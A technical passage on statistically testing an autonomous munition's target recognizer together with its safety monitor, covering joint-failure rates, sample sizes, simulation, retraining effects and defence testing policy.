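0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

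They therefore need 59 errors. A recognizer that errs on 2.09% of opportunities, like the one in the earlier example, makes that many in about 2,800 opportunities on average. The number of errors varies by chance, so testers who want to be 95% sure of collecting 59 need nearly 3,500 opportunities.

If the monitor misses any errors, the same claim needs more data.

| Misses in the test | Recognizer errors needed | Opportunities at a 2.09% error rate |
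|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,800 |
| 1 | 93 | 4,400 |
| 2 | 124 | 5,900 |
| 5 | 208 | 10,000 |

A good monitor is more likely to pass the larger tests. If its true miss rate is 2%, well within the claim, it has only a 30% chance of stopping all 59 errors, but about a 76% chance of missing no more than five out of 208. The testers must choose the number of errors and the permitted number of misses in advance. If they keep adding errors until the monitor passes, a bad monitor gets several chances to pass by luck.

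A stricter claim also requires more testing. To claim a conditional miss rate of at most 1%, the testers need 299 recognizer errors with no miss by the monitor, which takes about 14,300 opportunities.

Each named condition needs its own errors. Ten conditions with 59 errors each require 590 errors, but each of the ten claims would still have a 5% chance of being accepted wrongly. To have 95% confidence in all ten at once, the testers can divide that 5% by ten, which raises the requirement to 104 errors per condition. Collecting all 1,040 errors would take about 50,000 ordinary opportunities. Testers need far fewer if they choose objects that fool the recognizer. If the recognizer nominates 30% of tractors, about 200 tractor passes yield 59 errors.

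### Many images from a few vehicles

Those 59 errors have to be independent, and errors from repeated passes over the same vehicle are not. Suppose the testers fly past 12 tractors 20 times each, the recognizer errs every time, and the monitor stops all 240 errors. If the errors were independent, the upper limit on the conditional miss rate would be 1.2%. But the monitor will probably make the same decision about a given tractor on most passes, because its engine and outline hardly change.

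Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping reduces the amount of evidence:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of errors per vehicle, and r is the correlation between the monitor's decisions on the same vehicle. With 20 errors per tractor and r at 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 240 errors count as about 23 independent ones and the upper limit rises to 12%. If r is 1, they count as only 12, one per tractor, and the limit is 22%.

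When the monitor misses nothing, the trial can't be used to estimate r, so cautious testers count vehicles instead of passes. When there are some misses, testers can use the *bootstrap*. They draw 12 tractors at random from the 12 in the trial, allowing repeats, recalculate the miss rate, and repeat this several thousand times to see how much it varies. The method fails when there are no misses, because every redrawn sample also has none and the interval shrinks to a point. It is also unreliable with very few vehicles.

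The images are grouped by flight as well as by vehicle. All the images from one flight share the same weather and camera calibration, so a trial with 59 tractors on one cold morning provides evidence only about that morning's conditions. The testers should spread vehicles across many flights. If they calculate one interval by vehicle and another by flight, they should report at least the wider of the two. A model that includes both groupings may give an even wider interval.

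Gottschalk and colleagues made a similar choice when they estimated the data needed to test automated cars. They counted one image for every 1 to 10 metres driven, because neighbouring frames are alike, and called this an ad hoc assumption. Spacing images by distance works poorly for the munition, because a tractor may look like the same hot block from 100 metres further away.

### Why a low correlation is expensive to prove

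Gottschalk and colleagues worked out why a developer saves so little by testing the recognizer and monitor separately, then showing that their failures are almost uncorrelated, instead of testing them together.

Suppose the buyer will tolerate a joint failure rate, p_tol, of one per million opportunities. Showing this directly with 95% confidence takes about 3.0/p_tol, or 3 million, opportunities with no joint failures. If the failures were independent, each component could fail at a rate of √p_tol, or once per thousand opportunities, and the pair would still meet the limit. Showing this for both components with 95% confidence overall takes only about 3,700 opportunities each.

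When two components have the same small failure rate, p_sub, the joint failure formula is approximately

p(both fail) ≈ ρp_sub + p_sub²

If p_sub is 0.001, a correlation ρ of 0.001 makes the two terms equal and doubles the joint failure rate. The developer therefore has to show that ρ is no larger than about p_sub, which is √p_tol.

To find out how much data that takes, Gottschalk and colleagues use a standard transformation of the measured correlation, r:

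z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With N opportunities, z approximately follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 3). Near zero, z and r are almost equal. Even if the measured correlation is exactly zero, the upper 95% limit on ρ is therefore about 1.645/√N. This has to be no more than √p_tol, and squaring both sides gives

N ≥ 2.7 / p_tol

The developer needs 2.7 million opportunities to prove that the correlation is low enough, compared with 3 million for the direct test. The largest tolerable correlation is the square root of the tolerable joint failure rate, and the precision of the measurement improves only with the square root of N, so the two square roots cancel. (Gottschalk and colleagues describe the interval as two-sided, but their factor of 2.706 belongs to a one-sided one. A two-sided interval would need 3.8 million.)

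The bell curve is a rough approximation for failures this rare, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. Testers cannot distinguish one joint failure per million opportunities from two until they have observed millions of opportunities.

For automated driving, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that a direct test needs at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two independent subsystems would cut the number of images to about 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion.

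Using a conditional miss rate avoids the need to prove independence, but does not by itself reduce the amount of testing. A recognizer error rate of 2.09% and a conditional miss rate of 5% give a joint failure rate of about 0.00105. Testing that rate directly takes about 2,870 opportunities, almost the same as the 2,800 needed to collect 59 recognizer errors. Testers can collect those errors in fewer opportunities by deliberately choosing objects that make the recognizer err, but they then need a separate estimate of how often it errs in service.

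### Withholding whole conditions from training

Tests on sealed data measure performance only in conditions that somebody thought to include. To estimate how the pair would handle an unforeseen condition, developers can remove every image of one condition from both training sets, retrain both components and test them on the removed images. Removing a random tenth of the images would not work, because thousands of similar images would remain in the training sets.

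For the munition, the developers might remove all images with snow, or all images of trucks. They must also set the monitor's limit without using those images. If either component started from a network pretrained on similar scenes, the developers have not fully withheld the condition.

Suppose the developers repeat the test under ten conditions, and the monitor stops 95% of the recognizer's errors in nine of them but only 20% in the tenth. Average coverage is 87.5%, but the tenth result is the one to investigate because it reveals a blind spot that the two components can share.

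Developers can do a further run to test whether separate training data would close the gap. They withhold the condition from the recognizer but let a separate error predictor train on it. If the predictor now stops most of the errors, leaving the condition out of both training sets was an important cause of the gap. This comparison doesn't suit a novelty monitor, which has to model the recognizer's own training data.

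The retrained pair differs from the one in the weapon, so these tests cannot supply the conditional miss rate for the claim. They also cover only ten conditions. Even if the monitor did well in all ten, it could still do badly in up to 26% of new conditions, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes the ten were a random sample of everything the weapon might meet, but they are conditions for which somebody already had images.

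### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The two-by-two table treats every wrong nomination as equally harmful. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that can take the consequences into account. Each one compares average scores over the test data:

- *Safety gain* is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
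- *Residual hazard* is the safety score that a perfect recognizer would get minus the score with the monitor.
- *Availability cost* is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

In the simplest version, the safety score is 0 when a wrong answer gets past the monitor and 1 otherwise. The mission score is 0 when the monitor blocks a correct answer and 1 otherwise. For the 460 nominations in the invented trial, safety gain is 0.104 (48/460), residual hazard is 0.070 (32/460), and availability cost is 0.065 (30/460). Safety gain and residual hazard sum to 0.174, the share of nominations that were wrong. Dividing residual hazard by that share gives the conditional miss rate of 40% again.

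The division matters when comparing monitors. Guerin and colleagues tested two on a small image classifier, using CIFAR10 photographs with altered brightness. One monitor took its features from an autoencoder and the other from the classifier itself.

| Monitor's features | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors stopped | Correct answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
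| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |

The last two columns are the published measures divided by the classifier's shares of wrong and correct answers. The monitor that used the classifier's own features blocked wrong and correct answers at the same rate, so it did no better than rejecting images at random. This is not obvious from the published safety gain of 0.074.

Other scores can weight each error by how serious it is. Suppose the recognizer makes ten errors, eight on wrecks and two on ambulances, and the monitor stops only the ones on wrecks. The conditional miss rate is 20%, but if the assessor judges an attack on an ambulance to be 50 times as bad as an attack on a wreck, 93% of the weighted hazard remains. The weights are a moral and legal judgement, so the assessor should publish them with the unweighted counts.

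False inhibitions can also cause harm. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that rejects unsafe emergency landing sites for a drone. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored each candidate site separately, but only about a third when they scored the site where the drone would finally land. Rejecting a good site can leave the drone with no option except to open a parachute wherever it is. The safety score for a weapon that defends people against an incoming attack should likewise count the people the weapon fails to protect.

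### Fault injection and simulation

In *fault injection*, testers corrupt a component's data or disable part of the system to see how the recognizer and monitor respond together. For the munition, they might blur the camera image, repeat an old frame, delay the lidar data or cut power to the monitor's processor. For faults such as a power cut, the correct response is always to inhibit, so a single permission shows a defect in the logic.

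Testers should inject each fault at the point where it would arise. For example, ice on a shared window blurs the image that both components receive. A test that blurs only the recognizer's copy gives the monitor a sharp image that it would not have in service.

Guerin and colleagues tested a simulated car with a pedestrian detector, an emergency brake and a monitor. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if an object appeared implausibly suddenly. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. Across the runs, the researchers injected twelve kinds of image fault, including smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, most of them at several strengths.

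The monitor was much better at catching the detector's errors in individual frames than at preventing collisions. It caught about 76% of the frames in which the detector was wrong and raised a false alarm on 6.5% of all frames. Without the monitor, about 15% of the runs ended in a collision, and the monitor prevented only half of those. It also cut the car's driving time by 80%, because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

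The accident result is based on only about eight collisions (15% of 53 runs), of which the monitor prevented about four. Even if the runs were independent, a true miss rate anywhere from about 19% to 81% would fit that result. The runs also all used the same scene, which weakens the evidence further.

A simulator gives testers the exact position of every object and lets them repeat a dangerous event with and without the monitor. But it can also omit whatever the developers overlooked, because its *renderer*, the software that produces the images, can draw only the objects and effects that somebody put into it. If the people who planned the winter trials also ordered the library of simulated objects, the library may contain no tractors. A tractor that is in the library can still look wrong in infrared. The renderer needs a temperature for every surface, and a modeller who gives the whole engine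 cover a single temperature may remove the detail that distinguishes a tractor from an armoured vehicle, or add a false one.

Training in the simulator adds another shared cause of failure, because both components may learn to rely on a feature that exists only in rendered images, such as an unnaturally sharp edge between hot and cold surfaces. They would then do well in simulated tests but could fail together over a real field.

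To check the simulator, testers can recreate a real trial in it, vehicle by vehicle, and compare the opportunities on which both components failed in each. If the simulator gives roughly the right error rate for each component but reproduces only 5 of the 32 real joint failures, its estimate of the conditional miss rate cannot be trusted. It can still help testers check timing and permission logic and find suspicious cases to stage on the range, but simulated errors should not count towards the 59.

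### When an opponent chooses the conditions

All the confidence limits so far assume that the opportunities in the test resemble those in service. An opponent who wants the weapon to fail can break that assumption. In general, the average joint failure rate is

average rate = sum over conditions of (share of opportunities × rate in that condition)

Weather conditions occur at natural rates, but an opponent who discovers a condition in which both the recognizer and the monitor fail can try to create it as often as possible. If the two always fail together in a condition that makes up 1% of ordinary opportunities, and never fail together otherwise, their average joint failure rate is 1%. Under deliberate deception, that rate could approach 100%. A test of 59 randomly chosen ordinary opportunities has about a 55% chance of not including the condition.

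Testers should report results under deception separately and leave them out of the average. To get these results, a separate team tries to mislead the recognizer and monitor, within limits agreed for the test. The testers then report the worst outcome, how long the team worked, and what it knew about the components. If the team cannot mislead them in two weeks, that does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate against a better-informed opponent with more time.

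The team should also try to make the monitor inhibit attacks on valid targets, which an opponent may find easier than causing a wrong attack.

### What defence policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its 2012 version listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. The latest publicly known version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment, unless an exemption applies, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*.

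In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the policy's latest update. On 5 June, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order a new update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

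The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standardized methods for testing AI, some of which may stay classified. It defines robustness as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A monitor matters most outside those conditions, but the memorandum does not require measuring how often two components fail together.

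The Pentagon is also reorganizing its testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memo of 30 September 2026 that gave a new office for unmanned systems a central role. That office is likely to matter most for development testing, and a joint task force on autonomous warfare for operational testing. The plan emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. Programmes can still test the recognizer and monitor together under it, but those with little range time will struggle to collect enough errors from enough different vehicles.

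According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a Pentagon memo of 28 September requires approvers of counter-drone systems to accept test results from other services when commanders face the same threat. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This could spare testers a lot of pointless repetition, but a conditional miss rate measured over desert does not apply to farmland, even if the weapon and the threat are the same. If a report states its test conditions, the next approver can check whether the result applies.

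Individual projects may not apply written policy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the watchdog that serves the US Congress, covered projects that included automatic target recognition. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's survey of officials from ten projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so these answers may change. But testers normally work from a project's requirements, so they are unlikely to measure joint failures if the requirements omit them.

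Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It is unclear whether that directive or the Pentagon's detailed test guidance requires joint failure data. A buyer should check the current texts and not assume that a weapon that complies with them comes with a measured conditional miss rate. It is safer for the contract to require a two-by-two table for each named condition, the number of separate vehicles and flights the table covers, and access to the logs the testers used to fill it in.

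## Reassessing the pair after updates and in service

A joint test measures how well one version of the monitor catches the errors of one version of the recognizer. If the developers then retrain the recognizer to correct some of those errors, the monitor has a different set of errors to catch.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show that a checker's coverage depends on the component it checks. They applied Eckhardt and Lee's method to a working component and the checker that examines its output. Because the checker's input depends on the errors the component makes, a new version of the component could in principle move coverage to any value between 0 and 100%, even if the checker stayed the same.

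In a hypothetical trial, the infrared recognizer makes 100 errors, 60 on warm generators seen through an iced window and 40 on tractors in clear images. The monitor stops all 60 errors on generators and none on tractors, so its coverage is 60%. The developers then retrain the recognizer on blurred images, which cuts its errors on generators to 10 but raises its errors on tractors to 45. The recognizer now makes 45% fewer errors, but joint failures rise from 40 to 45 and coverage falls to 18%. An assessor who assumed that coverage was still 60% would have expected 22 joint failures.

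According to Popov and Strigini, an improvement is certain not to make the pair worse if the new version is right on some opportunities where the old one failed and fails on none where the old one was right. A programmer can sometimes show this for a small correction to ordinary code. But retraining can change weights throughout a network, and nobody can work out from the weights which answers will change. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a robotics study of versioning and rollback, notes that a retrained policy can be analyzed only by statistical comparison on held-out episodes.

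### A safer driver in a less safe car

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports this effect in a simulated car. A neural network drove the car using camera images and improved through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying examples to copy. The monitor was conventional software that stayed the same throughout. It used lidar to track obstacles and estimate their relative speed, and braked when the car came too close to stop safely.

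The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training. They combined 150 routes, four traffic settings and four random seeds into 2,400 scenarios and tested each saved version on all of them. The default setting had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Each scenario ran first without the monitor, until the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the controller's recorded actions with the monitor running. They logged its alerts but did not let it brake until two seconds before the crash. If it had been able to brake earlier, a false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the run would not have shown whether the monitor could handle it. Coverage here means the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

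| Training stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic: crashes per km without monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Default traffic: coverage | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Default traffic: crashes per km with monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles: crashes per km without monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Twice the vehicles: coverage | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
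| Twice the vehicles: crashes per km with monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |

In the setting with twice as many vehicles, the fifth controller crashed 26% less often than the second when both ran alone, but 18% more often when both ran with the monitor. With the monitor, it also crashed 4% to 14% more often than the second in the other three settings. Its average across all four settings was 0.174 crashes per kilometre with the monitor. An assessor who assumed the monitor's coverage was the same as with the second controller would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

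The monitor had its own sensor and no training data, so separating the components' sensors and training data does not prevent the problem. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that training removed hazards the monitor could have handled and left harder ones. They did not report which kinds of crash remained, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

They offer the result as proof that the effect can happen, and they don't claim that it is common or that their numbers apply to real cars. Their car was immature and crashed far more often than any real product could. The set-up also made it impossible for the monitor to cause accidents, such as by braking in front of another car, and counted every crash equally.

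Some of the 18% may be due to chance. Each controller had 600 runs per traffic setting, with at most one crash per run, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. The drop in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57 is much harder to attribute to chance, unless very few runs ended in a crash. However, all five controllers apparently came from a single training run, and another might have produced different results.

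No other group appears to have published a replication. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2021) is a workshop paper on an earlier stage of the same study. A weapon developer could run a similar experiment with few resources by saving the recognizer at several stages of training and testing the same monitor on each version's errors.

Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training the controller on the monitor's alerts would reduce coverage further. A munition's developers could easily do something similar by retraining the recognizer on labelled images that the monitor inhibited. The recognizer would improve mainly on errors that the monitor already stopped, so joint failures might barely fall. Images of errors that the monitor is known to have missed would be more useful for retraining.

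### Which changes need a new joint test

In an interview with Heyn and colleagues, one practitioner objected that safety had moved from the model to the monitor and said, "It should be the combination of the two that makes up safety." A project can apply this by giving each tested pair a single version number that covers the recognizer, monitor, sensor, image processing, target library and all limits. Changing any of these creates a new pair, and the old conditional miss rate does not automatically apply to it.

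Under the rule proposed here, which follows from Popov and Strigini's condition, a change that can only remove nominations or permissions needs a small test, while one that could create new joint failures needs a joint test that covers them.

| Change | Test required | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizer retrained, or its threshold lowered | Full joint test in every claimed condition | The monitor may miss the new errors |
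| Recognizer's threshold raised | Recalculation from existing logs | Nominations can only disappear |
| Monitor retrained, or its limit loosened | New monitor scored on sealed recordings of the current recognizer's errors | The recognizer's errors are the same, but the monitor may miss different ones |
| Monitor's limit tightened | Recalculation from existing logs, including false inhibitions | Permissions can only disappear |
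| New camera, lens, window or image processing | Full joint test with new recordings | The input to one or both components changes |
| Entry added to the target library | Joint test on the new target and its look-alikes, and replay of old recordings | The recognizer can make a new kind of error |
| Entry removed from the target library | Replay of old recordings | Nominations should only disappear, unless the software gives the object another label |
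| Network compressed or moved to another processor | Replay of old recordings, and a full joint test if any decision changes | Rounding can move a score across a limit |
| New region, season or enemy deception | Joint test in the new condition | Earlier results do not cover it |

Raising the recognizer's threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 cannot add a joint failure on any given opportunity. Coverage may still fall, because the remaining errors are those the recognizer makes with high confidence. A munition that attacks less often also flies longer and encounters more objects, so joint failures per flight could rise even though the rate per opportunity does not.

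Retraining the recognizer often requires changing the monitor. An error predictor uses the recognizer's internal values, so the ranges it recorded for those values are out of date after retraining. A novelty monitor has to model the new training set, so if developers add images of tractors, the monitor will also treat tractors as familiar.

Smaller tests depend on records that the project must start keeping before its first joint test. Testers need the raw sensor recordings, the true identity of each object, both components' decisions and exact copies of every version of each component. They can then run the old and new pairs on the same recordings and list every decision that changed.

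Even after light retraining, a replay can miss too many new errors to be sufficient. If a new recognizer makes no new errors on 2,800 recorded opportunities, its true rate of new errors could still be as high as about 0.11%, at 95% confidence. The earlier testing example allowed a joint failure rate of about 0.10%. If the monitor missed all the new errors, they could double that rate without any appearing in the replay.

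Full tests also use up sealed data. Developers who retrain every month and make claims about ten conditions would need at least 590 fresh recognizer errors each month. They can use less data by combining several changes into one update.

If an update fails its test, the safest response is to return to the last tested pair. The project must restore both components, because an old recognizer may never have been tested with a new monitor.

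The evidence for a pair can become outdated even if nobody changes the software. Heyn and colleagues call a model "stale" when its surroundings have changed so much that its performance is no longer acceptable. A monitor can indicate that the model needs retraining, but engineers must specify the monitor at design time, when they may not know what will change.

### What current guidance requires

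According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 already requires new testing if a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The tests must show that the system has kept its safety features and still operates as intended.

That requirement may change in the update President Trump ordered. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the administration wants to undermine safety protocols. Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* to set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons.

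The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is more specific about operational testing. Programme managers must define the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. Test strategies must list the measures that will need re-evaluation because of new sensors, new data or a changing threat. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for another platform, and support returning to earlier versions.

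According to the manual, many systems will contain several models, and testers should consider each one and their combined outcomes. This guidance would cover a recognizer with a learned monitor. But the only model metrics the manual names are accuracy, precision and recall, and others are to be tailored to the system, so a programme could follow it without counting the cases where both models fail. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning for now, so it may not apply to a monitor built on a vision-language model.

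The simulated car is a good reason to count retraining as a material change, even when the recognizer's own error rate has improved. Under the Pentagon's September memo on counter-drone systems, a material change permits a new safety review.

Civil guidance also covers changes during service. Hodge and colleagues say that developers must maintain a safety case throughout a system's life and log any violation of its requirements. Their update strategy specifies what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its effect and how to correct the problem. Under EASA's guidance, applicants should assess how optimizing a network, such as by pruning, affects its behaviour.

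### Why combat gives poor evidence

Combat rarely reveals what the nominated objects were, so even a year of it may provide less evidence than a trial. In another invented case, a service log contains 1,000 nominations, of which the monitor permitted 900 and inhibited 100. Investigators check a random 300 of the 900 strikes and find six wrong targets, which suggests about 18 in all. Nobody checks the 100 inhibited objects. Coverage was 83% if 90 of them were harmless, but only 10% if two were, in which case the other 98 inhibitions were false.

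Even the count of wrong strikes may be too low, because the munition's own infrared video may be the only record of what it attacked. An analyst watching that video sees the same hot block on dark ground that misled the recognizer, and may also conclude that it was an armoured vehicle. The analyst would then log the joint failure as a success. If analysts missed two-thirds of the joint failures this way, the recorded count would fall from 18 to 6, and coverage would appear to be 94% instead of 83%.

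Residents, journalists and ground patrols can provide independent evidence, but mostly about places they can reach. Even a close investigation may leave the truth uncertain, as it did after the Zaporizhzhia strike.

Retraining on combat images can make the blind spot worse. If the labels come from the recognizer, or from an analyst who saw only the same images, a tractor mistaken for an armoured vehicle enters the next training set labelled as one.

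Even without knowing what the object was, engineers can still use service logs to see how often each check inhibits, whether data arrive late and whether ground temperatures stay within the validated range. If the inhibition rate falls from 10% to 4% after an update, they should investigate, because the monitor could be making fewer false inhibitions or missing more errors.

For each opportunity, the log should contain the image, the recognizer's score, every check's reading and decision, the time and position, and the pair's version number. An attack usually destroys the munition's log, so the munition has to transmit the record before impact. If it has no radio, the only logs that survive are from flights that did not end in an attack.

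Investigators can fill some of the gaps by identifying a sample of the inhibited objects with another source, such as a reconnaissance drone with a visible camera after sunrise. The sample has to be random, because objects near a road that a patrol can reach safely may differ from the rest. If investigators identify 30 of the 100 objects in the example and 24 are harmless, about 80 of the 100 probably were, and coverage is about 82%. That estimate is rough because finding six wrong strikes in a sample of 300 is consistent with anywhere from about 7 to 39 among all 900. This uncertainty alone would put coverage between 67% and 92%.

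### Running the monitor without authority

Exercises with known targets give better evidence. Testers fly an unarmed munition, or an aircraft carrying the same sensor and software, over vehicles whose identities are recorded, and each decision the monitor makes is only logged. They can then score the pair as they would in a joint test.

Testers can also run the old and new monitors on the same images. If both receive the same 80 independent recognizer errors and disagree on 12, those 12 show which monitor stops more errors. If the new monitor stops ten and the old one stops the other two, the new one is probably better, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time if the two were equally good. The testers should also compare false inhibitions.

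In combat, the tested monitor must keep its authority to block attacks while the new one runs alongside it without that authority. Removing authority from the only monitor on an armed weapon would permit attacks it might have stopped. The objects on which the two monitors disagree are the most worth identifying, but investigators should not calculate a conditional miss rate from those objects alone.

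Trials in which the monitor has no authority to intervene don't test what happens after an inhibition, such as whether the munition turns away in time or returns to the same tractor. Testers also need flights on which the monitor can intervene, or paired runs in a simulator. Ferreira and colleagues describe driving simulations in which Stocco and colleagues ran the same scenarios with and without a monitor. Comparing the runs shows both the dangerous behaviour the monitor prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

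Military exercises tend to have plenty of armoured vehicles and few harmless objects. Planners therefore have to bring in harmless objects and place some of them on farmland that appears in neither component's training images.
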